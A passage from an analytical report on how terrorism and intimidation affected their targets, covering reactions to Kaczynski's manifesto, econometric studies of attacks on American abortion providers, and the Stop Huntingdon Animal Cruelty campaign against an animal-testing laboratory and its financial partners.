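Kaczynski's manifesto, "Industrial Society and Its Future", starts from the claim that people need to pursue goals that take effort and to reach a reasonable share of them. He called this the power process. He thought people in earlier societies met this need by finding food and shelter. Because industry has made survival easy, he argued, people now turn to "surrogate activities" such as sport, hobbies and scientific research, which cannot satisfy them. He also argued that large organisations require people to suppress anger and to treat relatives and strangers alike. He blamed these conditions for much of the depression and anxiety in modern societies.

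Kaczynski also argued against relying on regulation. Sydney Review of Books' *'. . . tell them I've gone to America.'* summarises his argument using cars and computers. People are at first free to use or ignore an invention, but society then reorganises itself around it until they depend on it and have to adapt their behaviour to it. Kaczynski believed this happened under any government and that no reform could stop it. The only remedy he saw was to destroy the industrial system, through a revolution against its technology and economy more than against any government.

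Kaczynski offered "wild nature" as an ideal to set against technology, but he wrote little in his manifesto about pollution, endangered species or other environmental damage. He explained near the beginning that environmental movements already dealt with it. He also attacked the political left at length, and he counted animal-rights activists among leftists.

### Blaming environmentalists

Commentators compared the Unabomber with environmentalists, partly in retaliation. Fleming recounts that the American left had blamed the Republican Party and the National Rifle Association for the Oklahoma City bombing, which an anti-government extremist had carried out. When the Unabomber's manifesto appeared five months later, the right blamed environmentalists for him. Tony Snow, a television host and former presidential speechwriter, wrote that the manifesto sounded like *Earth in the Balance*, a book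 by then-Vice President Al Gore.

In November 1995, the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market think tank, published a commentary linking the Unabomber to environmentalists. *Is the Unabomber an Ecobomber?* (Caruba, 1995) argued that the bomber's actions represented the goals of the environmental movement's leaders, based on similarities between his views and theirs. Caruba listed Al Gore, the population writer Paul Ehrlich and Lester Brown of the Worldwatch Institute as people who shared the bomber's view of industrial society. He quoted Gore's remark that people feel increasingly distant from their roots in the earth. He also quoted a complaint about technology from a 1970 environmental book, though he conceded that its author decried violence.

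That conclusion does not follow, because people can share a complaint and want opposite remedies. Gore wanted governments to pass better policies, while Kaczynski thought no policy could work. But the comparison was useful to Caruba, who went on to complain that environmental laws impeded whole sectors of the economy and took up thirty percent of Washington's regulatory budget. Readers who accepted the link with a murderer had a new reason to distrust those laws, whatever their merits.

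Ron Arnold, who targeted radical groups in particular, was an advocate of "wise use", the name that supporters of logging, ranching and mining on public land gave to their position. He put the Unabomber in the subtitle of his 1997 book *Ecoterror*. *Religion, Violence and Radical Environmentalism* (Taylor 1998) reports Arnold's claim that widespread terror was emerging from these groups and getting worse because the authorities did too little about it. Wise-use advocates had better evidence than Caruba did. Kaczynski had expressed sympathy for radical environmentalists, and court documents showed that he had drawn on their publications during his campaign. This doesn't show that the publications gave him his beliefs or that their other readers were dangerous.

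After Ted Kaczynski's arrest, radical environmentalists had to answer for him, and they disagreed about how. Taylor, who did long fieldwork among them, says the movement quickly distanced itself from him. One Earth First! group told an accuser, Barry Clausen, that it considered all life sacred, "even Barry Clausen's". But the activist Lee Dessaux thought it cowardly to disavow a fellow opponent of industry, and someone handed out an anonymous "Free Ted Kaczynski" flyer at Earth First!'s 1997 gathering. Because Earth First! had no leaders who could speak for everyone, a single flyer could undercut many disavowals.

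Anarchists who opposed technology had a harder task, since they shared more of Kaczynski's views. Fleming quotes one of the best known, John Zerzan, who defended him but objected that mail bombs could easily kill children and mail carriers. Fifth Estate's *The Unabomber and the Future of Industrial Society* compared his three killings with the far larger number of Iraqi deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, for which Americans had honoured General Colin Powell. This comparison may have satisfied the anarchist paper's own readers, but it did not address whether critics of technology condoned murder.

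Taylor raises the possibility that if opponents keep portraying a movement as terrorist, moderates may stay away and people drawn to violence may join, which would make the accusation truer over time. He takes this idea from research on racist groups. In 18 years of radical environmentalism, he found little evidence that activists intended to kill or maim anyone.

The commentators tried to link environmentalists with the bombings, but it is unknown how many people the accusation persuaded.

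### Was Kaczynski an environmentalist?

For several years, people argued about whether Kaczynski was an environmentalist mainly by pointing to resemblances, because researchers could not see the papers the FBI had taken from his cabin. The University of Michigan opened a large collection of copies in 2000, and a second archive, at Pennsylvania Western University, became available in 2021. Fleming used both. He defined environmentalism broadly, as a family of ideologies centrally concerned with ecology or nonhuman nature. He then tested whether Kaczynski's ideas fitted together as environmentalists' ideas do, and whether Kaczynski had got them from environmentalist sources. If he passed only the first test, he would count as an idiosyncratic environmentalist, and if he passed only the second, as a cousin of the environmentalists. If he failed both, he would fall outside environmentalism.

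The sources of Kaczynski's ideas are fairly clear. He did not hear of Earth First! until about 1987, nearly ten years into his bombing campaign. He took the ideas of the power process and surrogate activities from a zoologist and a psychologist, and much of his critique of technology from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul. His one real link to environmentalism is the idea of "wild nature", which he borrowed from the environmental historian Roderick Nash. Some earlier writers had dismissed this part of the manifesto as a late addition meant to win supporters, but Fleming found the same idea in a 1969 letter and a 1979 essay, and concludes that Kaczynski was sincere about it.

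Kaczynski saw nature differently from radical environmentalists, who tend to see it as a harmonious balance in which all life has value. He saw a violent struggle for survival, and this helped him justify killing. He valued wild places because people could live there without rules or supervision, and wrote in a letter that neglected wasteland was better for this than a national park. In the 1970s he corresponded with Friends of the Earth, hoping to meet people who shared his views on technology. He later drafted advice that Earth First! devote at least half of its journal to coverage of the industrial system's development, including genetic engineering and computers.

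Fleming also argues that a radical environmentalist might accept a technology that helped preserve the wilderness. Kaczynski conceded that careful planning might one day solve society's environmental problems, but he would still have wanted to destroy the industrial system. Fleming therefore classes him as an anti-technology terrorist whose views were at most distantly related to environmentalism.

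Barnett (2015), in *20 Years Later*, takes the opposite view, as Arnold had. He analysed the manifesto using a framework for studying how movement leaders persuade people. He doubts that Kaczynski meant to lead a large movement, and finds it more plausible that Kaczynski hoped to rouse environmental extremists who already agreed with him. He notes that Kaczynski described radical environmentalists as already exalting nature and opposing technology, and set out a strategy for them. Barnett also sees echoes of the manifesto in the Earth Liberation Front, which committed several arsons in the year after the manifesto was published, attacked costly buildings and spread its message in simple slogans.

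Much of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. Barnett asks whom Kaczynski was trying to rouse, and Fleming agrees that he hoped to recruit radical environmentalists. But people sometimes recruit from groups whose beliefs they don't share, so his choice of audience doesn't prove what he believed. The case that he influenced the Earth Liberation Front is weaker still. The Front had existed in Britain since 1992, three years before the manifesto was published, and many saboteurs choose costly targets and simple slogans without his advice. Unlike Kaczynski, its members also had a rule against harming people. Barnett writes only that the manifesto may have been a catalyst.

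Fleming answered the accusation 29 years after it was made. Anyone with a newspaper could make the comparison in 1995, but checking it properly required archives that opened years later.

### What the comparison cost the Heartland Institute

In at least one case, the comparison hurt the people who made it. In May 2012 the Heartland Institute, a libertarian think tank that disputes mainstream climate science, put Kaczynski's face on an electronic billboard outside Chicago beside the words "I still believe in Global Warming. Do you?" It planned others showing the murderer Charles Manson and the Cuban leader Fidel Castro, according to Mother Jones' *Heartland* (2012). Bangor Daily News' *Plug pulled on controversial global warming billboard* (2012) reports that Heartland's president, Joseph Bast, agreed to switch off the first billboard within about a day, after an outcry from allies as well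 as opponents.

Bast said he wanted to show that the most prominent believers in global warming were not scientists. Maclean's' *Lumping global warming believers in with the Unabomber proves catastrophic* quotes Republican congressman James Sensenbrenner complaining that such tactics distracted from "our message". Some speakers pulled out of Heartland's climate conference. *Unabomber billboard continues to hurt Heartland Institute* (Kuipers, 2012) reports that the insurers State Farm and USAA withdrew their support, and that State Farm cited the billboard as its reason.

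Estimates of the loss come mainly from Heartland's critics. Oil Change International's *Haemorrhaging Heartland still in denial* counts eleven organisations that left and cites an estimate by the campaign group Forecast the Facts that Heartland lost at least $825,000, over 35% of what it had planned to raise from companies in 2012. A critical blog post, Scholars and Rogues' *Bast responds to Laden et al's criticism of the Heartland Institute* (2013), later put lost corporate donations at $1.315 million. Bast had replied to critics by citing Heartland's "receipts", a word Scholars and Rogues considered too vague to show that donations had held up.

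The billboard caused only some of these losses. Some companies had already cut their funding after a leak exposed Heartland's donors, and the billboard sped up the departures, according to Mother Jones' *Heartland Institute Adviser*. Activists were also pressing the remaining donors to leave. Bast acknowledged that the campaign had done serious harm, but he blamed some of the trouble on his own weakness in financial management, Goldenberg (2012) reports in *Heartland Institute In Financial Crisis After Billboard Controversy*.

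Heartland was probably damaged partly because it had insulted so many people. Caruba accused a few well-known environmentalists, whom his readers probably already distrusted. Heartland compared a murderer with everyone who accepted climate science, including many customers of its corporate funders. It also did not try to show that the people it insulted shared Kaczynski's ideas. His manifesto mentioned the greenhouse effect, but his case against technology did not depend on it.

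### Readers who took the argument seriously

Edward Tenner, a historian of technology, recalls in *Bloody-Minded Philosophers* that most academics and journalists first met the manifesto with condescension or scorn. Kirkpatrick Sale was an exception. He had just published a book about the Luddites, the English workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century, when the FBI asked him to review the manuscript. In an article for *The Nation*, excerpted in *April 3, 1996* (Sale, 2015), he agreed that reform is not enough to change a society's direction and allowed that revolution might sometimes be necessary. But he could not work out what kind of revolution Kaczynski wanted, and he found it peculiar that a man who was killing people for his cause treated violence as optional.

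Within days, an opponent had used Sale's article against him. In *Unabomber*, Postrel (1995) quoted his judgement that the manifesto came from a rational and serious man, and called the bomber "the violent arm of Sale's movement of resistance". She made this comparison although she granted that agreeing with a terrorist's philosophy is different from endorsing terrorism, and that Sale did not defend the bomber's methods. Her reading of the manifesto was closer to the text than Caruba's, because she recognised its attack on science itself and compared Kaczynski mainly with critics of technology.

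Kaczynski's sanity mattered to everyone who had written similar criticisms of technology. If his beliefs were delusions, the public could learn nothing from them about other critics. If he was sane, his argument deserved to be judged like any other, but it was also easier to present him as the logical outcome of the other critics' arguments. In court, neither side wanted to treat the bombings as political. His lawyers argued, over his objections, that he was seriously mentally ill, and prosecutors said he killed out of hatred and a desire for revenge.

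The political scientist James Q. Wilson rejected the claim that Kaczynski was mad in *The New York Times*. Fleming quotes him as calling the manifesto's language "clear, precise and calm" and arguing that, if a madman wrote it, then Rousseau, Paine and Marx were scarcely more sane. Wilson wanted to show that Kaczynski was competent to represent himself in court, and he did not defend the ideas. Taylor notes that all three psychology experts who examined Kaczynski for the court diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia, but the legal scholar Michael Mello, who corresponded with Kaczynski extensively, called the evidence for that diagnosis "surprisingly flimsy".

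Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had more reason than most to ignore Kaczynski's manifesto. Kaczynski had badly injured his friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, in 1993, and Joy had felt that he could easily be the next target. In 1998 the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave Joy part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. One passage warned that people would never deliberately hand power to intelligent machines but might drift into dependence on them, leaving them more and more decisions because the results were better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. It also warned that if humans kept control, a tiny elite would hold it and would no longer need everyone else's work. Kurzweil did not reveal until the next page that Kaczynski had written the passage.

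In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) calls the bombings murderous and criminally insane, but admits to seeing some merit in the reasoning of a passage from the Unabomber's manifesto. He started giving the passage to friends and watching how they reacted when they learned who had written it, an informal way to separate the argument from the man. Joy was a successful computer designer and the bomber had maimed a friend of his, so no one could plausibly accuse him of sympathising with the bomber, but he still thought it necessary to say that he was not a Luddite.

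Joy's essay started a debate about the ideas themselves. He wanted scientists to give up research on technologies that can copy themselves, such as microscopic robots. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that these technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. The debate would probably have happened without the bombings. Joy traced his unease to hearing Kurzweil talk about robots, before he had read Kaczynski's passage. After reading it, he found a similar warning in a book by Hans Moravec, a leading robotics researcher who expected robots to succeed humanity.

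### Little sign of an effect on regulation

Neither Fleming nor Barnett connects the bombings with any rule on computing, genetics or nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). This is only weak evidence that the bombings led to no such rule, because Fleming was classifying an ideology and Barnett was analysing rhetoric. To settle the question, someone would have to search legislative hearings and agency records for officials who cited the attacks or the manifesto when they proposed a restriction.

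There are other reasons to expect that Kaczynski had little influence on regulation. He thought reform was futile and never asked for a rule, and he had no organisation to turn his views into a bill. For most of his bombing campaign, nobody knew what he objected to. In genetics, the American government issued safety guidelines for gene-splicing research in 1976, two years before his first bomb, after scientists raised the alarm. Later rules in that field could build on this precedent, so they can be explained without his bombings.

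The bombings could also have discouraged regulation, if people who favoured limits kept quiet for fear of sounding like the Unabomber. Joy insisted that he was no Luddite, which suggests that critics felt some of this pressure. The effect would be very hard to measure, because there is no record of proposals that people were afraid to make.

### Later imitators

In 2010, a police sniper killed James Lee after he tried to take hostages at the Discovery Channel's headquarters in Maryland. The incident led Tenner to revive the old worry about copycats. He thought publishing the manifesto had set a dangerous precedent, though he accepted that it may have saved lives by leading to Kaczynski's arrest. Tenner admits that the parallel is loose. Lee had protested openly and apparently peacefully before he turned to violence, whereas Kaczynski had hidden for 17 years.

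The manifesto is now available in more than a dozen languages, and Fleming reports that it has inspired radicals from anarchists to neo-fascists. Some of its admirers want to protect nature by authoritarian or racist means. Kaczynski rejected racial supremacy and wrote an essay against these "ecofascists" in 2020, but he could not control who used his name.

Kaczynski's influence is most explicit in Mexico. In August 2011 a parcel bomb injured two professors at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology near Mexico City. A group calling itself Individuals Tending Toward the Wild claimed responsibility, denouncing nanotechnology and drawing on Kaczynski's writings.

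The effect on Mexican nanotechnology is much less clear. Researchers had good reason to be afraid, and universities to spend more on security, but this does not show that scientists did less research. Finding out would require a difference-in-differences comparison of researchers, students and grants in nanotechnology with those in a field the group had not threatened.

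## How threats and killings affected clinics, laboratories and their suppliers

The clearest evidence on whether violence can shrink a service that stays legal comes from economists' comparative research on American abortion clinics. Violence can drive staff away, raise the cost of security and insurance, and persuade landlords, banks and builders that serving a clinic is not worth the trouble. People who wanted the service then go elsewhere or go without, and the attacks reduce the practice only to the extent that people go without.

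### Killings and threats at abortion clinics

More killings soon followed the murder of David Gunn in March 1993. In July 1994 Paul Hill, a former minister, killed the doctor John Britton and his volunteer escort, James Barrett, outside a clinic in the same city, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *A timeline of other recent abortion-related violence*. That December John Salvi attacked two clinics in Brookline, Massachusetts, and killed two receptionists. In 1998 attackers killed a security guard, Robert Sanderson, and a doctor, Barnett Slepian. Scott Roeder shot the doctor George Tiller in his church in Wichita, Kansas, in May 2009. The latest deaths on the National Abortion Federation's list are from November 2015, when a gunman killed a police officer and two other people at a Planned Parenthood clinic in Colorado Springs. Seven of the 11 people killed were not doctors, so receptionists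 and escorts also had reason to be afraid.

Threats are far more common than killings. The National Abortion Federation's *2025 Violence & Disruption Report* counts 81 death threats or threats of harm in 2025, up from 38 the year before, and 40 cases of stalking, up from 19. Arsons rose from none to four and blockades from one to six. Assaults rose from 19 to either 23 or 25 (the federation gives both figures). Reports of harassing messages and calls rose from 1,899 to 69,740, but 65,235 of them came from one campaign against a clinic in Boulder, Colorado, that had planned a sex-education camp. Without that campaign, the total would have been 4,505, still more than double the 2024 figure. The federation warns against reading much into year-to-year changes because so many clinics have closed or moved since 2022.

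Clinics lost staff because of these pressures. In 2005, a year with little violence, 23% of facilities in one survey said that at least one employee had resigned that year because of violence, harassment or intimidation. The figure does not show how many of these employees the clinics replaced. Security also costs money, and in 2025 the federation gave its first security grants, to 50 clinics.

Clinics also depend on people who have no particular commitment to abortion. The federation says that activists stopped a clinic from opening in Beverly Hills, California, by pressuring city officials and the landlord. They have since harassed construction workers at other sites and pursued one clinic's landlord at another of the landlord's businesses. The activists did not need a change in the law to do any of this, and the landlords had little to gain by resisting.

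### How much attacks reduced local services

Jacobson and Royer (2010), in *Aftershocks*, tried to measure the overall effect. They counted more than 300 arsons, bombings, acid attacks on buildings, and murders aimed at American abortion providers between 1973 and 2003. Most records of these attacks came from the federal agency that investigates arson and explosives. They matched the attacks to monthly counts of births and to a county-by-county census of abortions and providers by the Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that supports abortion rights. The birth and abortion data ran to 2000. By then, attackers had struck in 140 of the counties studied.

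A simple comparison of attacked counties with the rest would be badly misleading, because attackers went where the clinics were. Attacked counties had almost four times the abortion rate of counties without attacks, and nearly six times as many women of childbearing age. When the two economists ran the naive comparison, violence appeared to increase the number of providers. They therefore compared each county with itself before and after its first attack, and used the other counties to estimate what would have happened anyway. In simplified form, their model is

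*Y* = county effect + year effect + smooth trend + *β* × After + other factors + error

*Y* is the number of abortions per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44, or of providers per 100,000, in one county in one year. "After" equals 1 in the years following the first attack and 0 otherwise. The county effect accounts for lasting differences between counties, the year effect for national changes, and the trend for any gradual rise or fall around the time of the attack. The other factors include incomes, employment and state abortion laws. *β* is the estimated effect of violence after accounting for all of these.

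After an attack on an abortion provider, the number of providers in the county fell by 6% to 9% and the abortion rate fell by 8% to 9%. Nearly all the attacks were on providers outside hospitals. For those providers, the declines were 10% to 14% and lasted for years. There was no clear change at hospitals.

The estimates still depend on the assumption that attacks did not coincide with some other local turn against abortion. Jacobson and Royer checked newspapers and found no rise in local abortion headlines before attacks. They also repeated the analysis using only counties with a similar predicted risk of attack, using only counties attacked at some point, and allowing each county a separate trend. The estimates mostly shrank a little. With separate trends, abortions outside hospitals fell by 7% to 8% in the two narrower samples, compared with 10% to 11% in the main analysis. The local effect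 appears real, though perhaps slightly smaller than the main estimates.

Medium-sized clinics suffered most. The number of providers performing 400 to 999 abortions a year fell by about a third, while the number performing 1,000 or more hardly changed. The largest clinics often belong to national organisations such as Planned Parenthood, which can pay for repairs and guards. But the data are by county, not by clinic, so in some places a large clinic may have closed and a medium-sized one may have grown to take its patients, which would also leave the county with one fewer medium-sized clinic.

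Some of the decline must have come from physical damage, since patients cannot use a burned clinic. But the costliest attacks did not produce the largest declines, and abortions also fell by about 8.5% in the counties best supplied with providers, where patients had other clinics to use. After a murder or attempted murder, which did not damage buildings, the number of providers outside hospitals fell by more than 75%. This estimate rests on only three cases and could be far off. Still, most of the loss was among fairly small providers, although the killers had chosen large ones, so doctors who had not been attacked seem to have stopped offering abortions out of fear.

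### Where the patients went

A fall in abortions in one county may mean that women had children they did not want, or that they drove to the next county. Birth records help to separate the two, because they list births by where the mother lives. Births to women in attacked counties rose by about 1% between seven and 11 months after an attack and then returned to normal. The total increase follows from the average of 852 births a month in those counties:

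0.010 × 852 births × 5 months × 140 counties ≈ 5,960 births

(The paper prints 5,694, apparently with two digits swapped.) In the year after each attack, the same counties had about 46,000 to 70,000 fewer abortions in total. So only around a tenth of the missing abortions became births.

Most of the abortions lost in attacked counties moved to counties nearby. Abortions outside hospitals fell by 3.85 per 1,000 women in the attacked county. In counties within 50 miles of an attack, they rose by the equivalent of 2.5 per 1,000 women in the attacked county, offsetting about 65% of the fall. The margin of error is wide enough to allow for a complete offset. If the point estimates are right, roughly a quarter of the missing abortions appear neither as births nor as abortions in nearby counties. Some women may have travelled more than 50 miles, and some clinics may have stopped reporting all the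 abortions they performed.

Women went without abortions mainly where there were few other providers. Births rose by 1.3% to 1.4% in counties with low or middling numbers of providers, and not at all in those with the most. Otherwise, demand changed very little. In an earlier study at a clinic in Buffalo, New York, which Jacobson and Royer cite, protesters approached 300 women entering the clinic. Many were upset, but none changed her mind. Jacobson and Royer conclude that the attackers failed to obstruct the market for abortion as a whole, but placed heavy burdens on patients and staff.

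They acknowledge a gap in that conclusion. The year effect removes anything that happened everywhere at once, including fear, so *β* would not capture a medical student in Ohio who read about the Florida murders and chose another specialty. Over the same decades, the number of providers per woman fell by more than 40% from its peak. Even if every county had suffered an attack, the local effect, a loss of 6% to 9%, would account for less than a quarter of that fall. Whether nationwide fear explains more is unknown.

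The findings also come from a period when the next clinic was usually within driving distance. The National Abortion Federation counts more than 60 facilities that closed in 2023 and at least 11 more in 2024 as state bans took effect. Nearly one in five patients crossed a state line in 2023. An attack on a clinic that serves several states could now leave many more women without an alternative. But the abortion pill, which American regulators approved at the very end of the study period, gives some women an option that does not depend on a nearby surgical clinic.

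### Wichita after the murder of George Tiller

After Tiller was murdered in 2009, his family closed his clinic, the last in Wichita to offer abortions. The average attack did not lead to a closure, and according to Jacobson and Royer, none of the earlier murders had closed a clinic permanently, perhaps because those clinics employed several doctors. Mila Means, a local physician, tried to add abortions to her family practice, but her landlord refused for fear of violence, according to the ACLU of Maine.

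Julie Burkhart, who had worked for Tiller for seven years, reopened a clinic in the same building in April 2013. Hiring an architect who did not fear a boycott was an ordeal, according to the Southeast Missourian's *New abortion clinic opens in former Tiller facility*. The clinic performed about 1,200 abortions in its first year, the Associated Press (2014) reported.

After four years without abortion services, the city regained only some of them. The new clinic offered abortions only up to 14 weeks of pregnancy, whereas Tiller had also performed them after viability, the point at which a fetus could survive outside the womb. Kansas had banned post-viability abortions in the meantime, according to WGBH's *Abortion Services Return to Town Where George Tiller Was Murdered* (2014). The murder ended Tiller's later abortions, and the ban would have stopped a successor from resuming them.

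### The campaign against Huntingdon's banks and investors

Abortion clinics usually have committed staff and determined patients. Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty looked for people who were less committed to its target, Huntingdon Life Sciences, which tested drugs and chemicals on animals at a site in Cambridgeshire. A television documentary had exposed abuse of animals at the company in 1997, and a court had fined it heavily. Gregg Avery, who began the campaign in 1999, said the group had a hard core of about ten people and the laboratory was "in the middle of nowhere". He concluded that they could do more damage to the company's finances, he told an interviewer quoted in The Independent's *Animal rights group ends 15-year campaign against experiments at Huntingdon*.

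Secondary targeting is pressure on a company's banks, insurers, suppliers or customers instead of the company itself. It exploits the fact that these firms have less to lose by giving in. Huntingdon's managers would lose their whole business if they gave in, but a bank would lose one modest account. A few frightening letters or a crowd outside a director's home could easily harm the bank more than losing the account would. Activists later targeted even firms that merely insured Huntingdon's partners, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *British Arrest Animal Rights Activists*.

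In March 2000 the campaign threatened to picket Huntingdon's 1,700 private investors in Britain, and hundreds sold their shares at once. *That sinking feeling* (2001), an article in the investor-relations magazine IR Impact, describes what followed in the City of London. The fund manager Phillips & Drew sold its large stake after bomb threats. HSBC and Barclays stopped holding the shares for clients. Brokers stopped making a market in them after activists threatened staff in their homes. The share price fell 87%, from 27.5p in early 2000 to around 3.5p in late 2001.

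Lenders responded very differently. NatWest, Huntingdon's bank for many years, had kept the account despite demonstrations, damage to its cash machines and threats to its directors, according to The Spectator (2001). The Royal Bank of Scotland then took over NatWest and in January 2001 refused to renew Huntingdon's loan of about £22 million, which brought the company within days of bankruptcy. An anonymous investor, later identified as the American firm Stephens Inc, provided credit at the last minute. Animal Aid, a British group opposed to animal experiments, called the rescue no more than a stay of execution in *Huntingdon's 11th hour reprieve* (2001).

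A Huntingdon spokesman thought activists had never before singled out a mid-sized company in this way. They usually chose much larger ones, which had the resources to wait out a campaign. Montpellier, a building firm with a contract for a new laboratory at Oxford, was vulnerable in the same way. The Independent reported that its shares fell 20% after activists wrote to its investors and told them to look at what had happened to Huntingdon. The City had no common plan for such threats, so each firm decided alone whether to withdraw, and every withdrawal left the remaining firms more exposed.

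### How Huntingdon survived

After nearly all commercial banks had stopped serving Huntingdon, the British government arranged for it to use one of the Department of Trade and Industry's accounts at the Bank of England, which normally serves only government departments and other banks. The Independent's *Bank of England agrees to bail out animal testing company* reports that the account would handle more than £100 million a year in receipts and payments. The government was providing a banking service rather than the bailout the headline suggests, and officials said Huntingdon would keep looking for a commercial bank. The company had warned that without one it would have to move its operations abroad.

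Some of Huntingdon's allies copied the activists' tactic of putting pressure on its business partners, but with the aim of discouraging them from leaving. The Association of Medical Research Charities, whose 112 members had spent £540 million on research in a year, wrote to HSBC to question its withdrawal. The association's chief executive told Nature Medicine that the charities had lost confidence in the bank. A bank that dropped Huntingdon to avoid trouble now risked offending much bigger customers.

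Huntingdon gave up its London listing and exchanged its shares for those of a new American parent, Life Sciences Research. Shah (2001), in *Huntingdon Life forced to quit London for US shares listing*, reports that the company cited easier trading, while activists called the move a huge setback for the company. The move also hid the identities of small investors, because American rules protected them better. But activists were already operating in the United States, where in July 2001, before the company announced the move, they damaged a boat belonging to a Bank of New York executive. The bank kept Huntingdon as a client.

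The campaign appeared to win again on September 7, 2005, when the New York Stock Exchange postponed the listing of Life Sciences Research on the day it was due to join. *Animal extremists get company delisted?* (Pincock) reports that the exchange's president told the company's chief executive, Brian Cass, shortly before trading began, when its executives were already in the building, and gave no reason. The biotechnology industry's trade body, BIO (2005), called the postponement an apparent reaction to threats and asked the exchange to reconsider. In October the exchange's lawyer told a Senate committee that he apologised to the company for the timing, but that confidentiality rules prevented him from explaining the decision (India Environment Portal, *New York stock exchange says still reviewing life sciences listing*, 2005). Intimidation is the most likely explanation, but the exchange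 did not confirm it.

The company joined NYSE Arca, the exchange's electronic market, fifteen months after the postponement. An opinion piece, First Things' *Huntingdon Life Sciences Listed on NYSE*, suggested that a federal law against attacks on animal businesses had emboldened the exchange. The law was very recent, but the writer offered this explanation only as a guess.

The campaign ended in 2014, after British courts had jailed its leaders. It had targeted more than 40 companies over 15 years. Prosecutors put the cost of damage and security in Britain and continental Europe at £12.6 million, and the British government spent more than £1 million protecting the site. Attackers had beaten Cass outside his home, and others had burned employees' cars. Yet Huntingdon was still testing on animals, with a turnover of £73 million in 2012 and a small profit. The company said its research business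 had grown even in the worst years.

The campaign failed in its aim of closing Huntingdon. But the company's survival in 2001 depended on one American investor and unprecedented help from the state, and a laboratory with less support might well have closed. Closing Huntingdon might not have reduced the number of animals used in experiments by much, because drug companies would still have needed safety tests and would probably have paid another laboratory to run them, much as abortion patients went to the next county.

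### From universities to researchers' homes

Individual scientists cannot expect the Bank of England to rescue them. Grens's *Shift in Animal Research-Related Attacks* summarises a 2014 study by the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology (FASEB), which represents biological scientists. The study covered 220 illegal incidents. The table compares the main targets before and after 2000.

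| Target | 1990s | 2000–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 61% | 13% |
| Individuals' homes or property | 9% | 46% |
| Investors | 0% | 11% |
| Business partners | 0% | 6% |

The figures are consistent with security at laboratories pushing attacks toward homes, since a university can guard a laboratory more easily than the homes of everyone who works in it. Activists may also have learned from the Huntingdon campaign that individuals give way sooner than institutions. The percentages can't distinguish between these explanations, or show whether attacks on homes rose or attacks on universities fell. But The Washington Times (2008) reported that activists in Berkeley and elsewhere were increasingly going to scientists' front doors, and that some used fire, flooding and acid.

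Some scientists gave up their research. The best known is Dario Ringach, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who stopped his research on monkeys in 2006 after activists harassed him and his family. American Scientist's *Winners and Losers in the Animal Research Wars* notes that most researchers in his position carried on. Three years after he stopped, Ringach and a colleague, David Jentsch, publicly urged scientists to condemn extremism together and called the usual silence "no longer tenable", as Scientific American's *Scientists targeted by opponents of animal research speak out* reports.

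In a survey by the journal *Nature*, quoted in a National Review blog post, 26 respondents, about 15% of those badly affected by activism, said they had changed the direction or practice of their research. These figures imply that only about 170 respondents had been badly affected, and a survey of working scientists would tend to miss anyone who had left the field. One American academic had become "much less willing" to study primates after violent protests.

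The effect on recruitment into science may matter more, but it is harder to measure. In 1999 vandals did more than $2 million of damage at the University of Minnesota. Richard Bianco, a vice president there, told *American Scientist* that the money was the least of the problems, because people who saw such attacks did not want to go into science. University leaders elsewhere shared this worry. The worry is plausible, but none of them offered enrolment figures, and students choose careers for many reasons.

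Attacks on homes have since become less common. FASEB's *Animal Research Activism* (2023) describes a shift toward lobbying, media campaigns and lawful pressure on suppliers such as airlines. But Charalambakis (2023), in *FASEB Publishes New Animal Research Activism Report*, says the newer campaigns lead many researchers to fear for their safety and leave science. FASEB campaigns for animal research and gives no count of these departures, so "many" should be read with some caution.

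### Who gained

Organisations large enough to absorb the cost fared best. Big abortion clinics stayed open where medium-sized ones closed, and clinics in neighbouring counties gained patients. Jacobson and Royer found no growth among the biggest clinics in the attacked counties, so those clinics did not visibly benefit from the violence.

No comparable study exists for animal research. By late 2001 American institutions held most of the institutionally owned shares in Huntingdon, and Stephens had gained a client that British banks had abandoned, but the laboratory stayed in Cambridgeshire. The company threatened to leave Britain while it was asking ministers for help, so the threat is evidence only of what it told them. Showing that other countries gained would require tracing contracts, grants or scientists that moved because of the attacks. Ringach's decision to give up his experiments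 may have benefited only the animals he would have used, and even that depends on whether another laboratory did similar work.

### From secrecy to openness

Times Higher Education's *Why animal researchers are ending their silence* (2014) reports that extremists attached bombs to researchers' cars in the 1980s and 1990s. For years British universities responded to the danger by saying as little as possible about their animals. Silence may have protected individuals, but it left opponents to describe the work, and people began to suspect that laboratories were hiding something.

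In 2014 the advocacy organisation Understanding Animal Research launched the Concordat on Openness on Animal Research. Institutions that sign it promise to be clear about when and why they use animals, to communicate more about the research, to look for ways to help the public find out more, and to report on their progress. By 2025 it had 132 British signatories, according to *Creative pedagogic methods for self-guided embodied thinking and learning about animal research*. Some signatories publish the number and kinds of animals they use, and others offer virtual tours or films about an animal technician's working day. *Between animal research and animal welfare* notes that Australia and New Zealand now have similar agreements.

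The order of events suggests that openness did not cause the decline in violence. Police had arrested 32 people in the Huntingdon campaign in 2007, seven years before the openness agreement, and protests there had run at a low level for years. *Open Transparent Communication about Animals in Laboratories* argues that news of the harassment of one animal breeder's staff alarmed the public and helped to bring in a tougher law, which may have made it safe enough for laboratories to open up. *The Challenging Road towards a Unified Animal Research Network in Europe* attributes the fall in crime across Europe to better policing and a collapse in public support for extremists.

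Openness has not led to renewed attacks. *Animal Research, Accountability, Openness and Public Engagement* described the targeting of institutions as at a worldwide low in 2019, five years after the agreement. The fear of bad publicity may also have been excessive, since the experiments in *Public controversy and citizens’ attitude formation about animal research* suggest that a single critical news report is unlikely to change public opinion. But the same work advises scientists to take personal threats very seriously.

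There is less evidence that openness has made animal research more popular. The 2019 paper also cites evidence that public acceptance had fallen over the previous two decades. Critics complain that institutions choose what to reveal, and *Critiquing imaginaries of ‘the public’ in UK dialogue around animal research* objects to the assumption that people who oppose the experiments must be misinformed. In the United States, which had no such national agreement, Pew Research Center polls cited by FASEB found that the share of adults opposed to using animals in research rose from 43% in 2009 to 52% in 2018. Attacks on scientists' homes were becoming rarer in those years, and FASEB links the rise in opposition to the movement's lawful campaigns.

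## Laws passed to protect the targets

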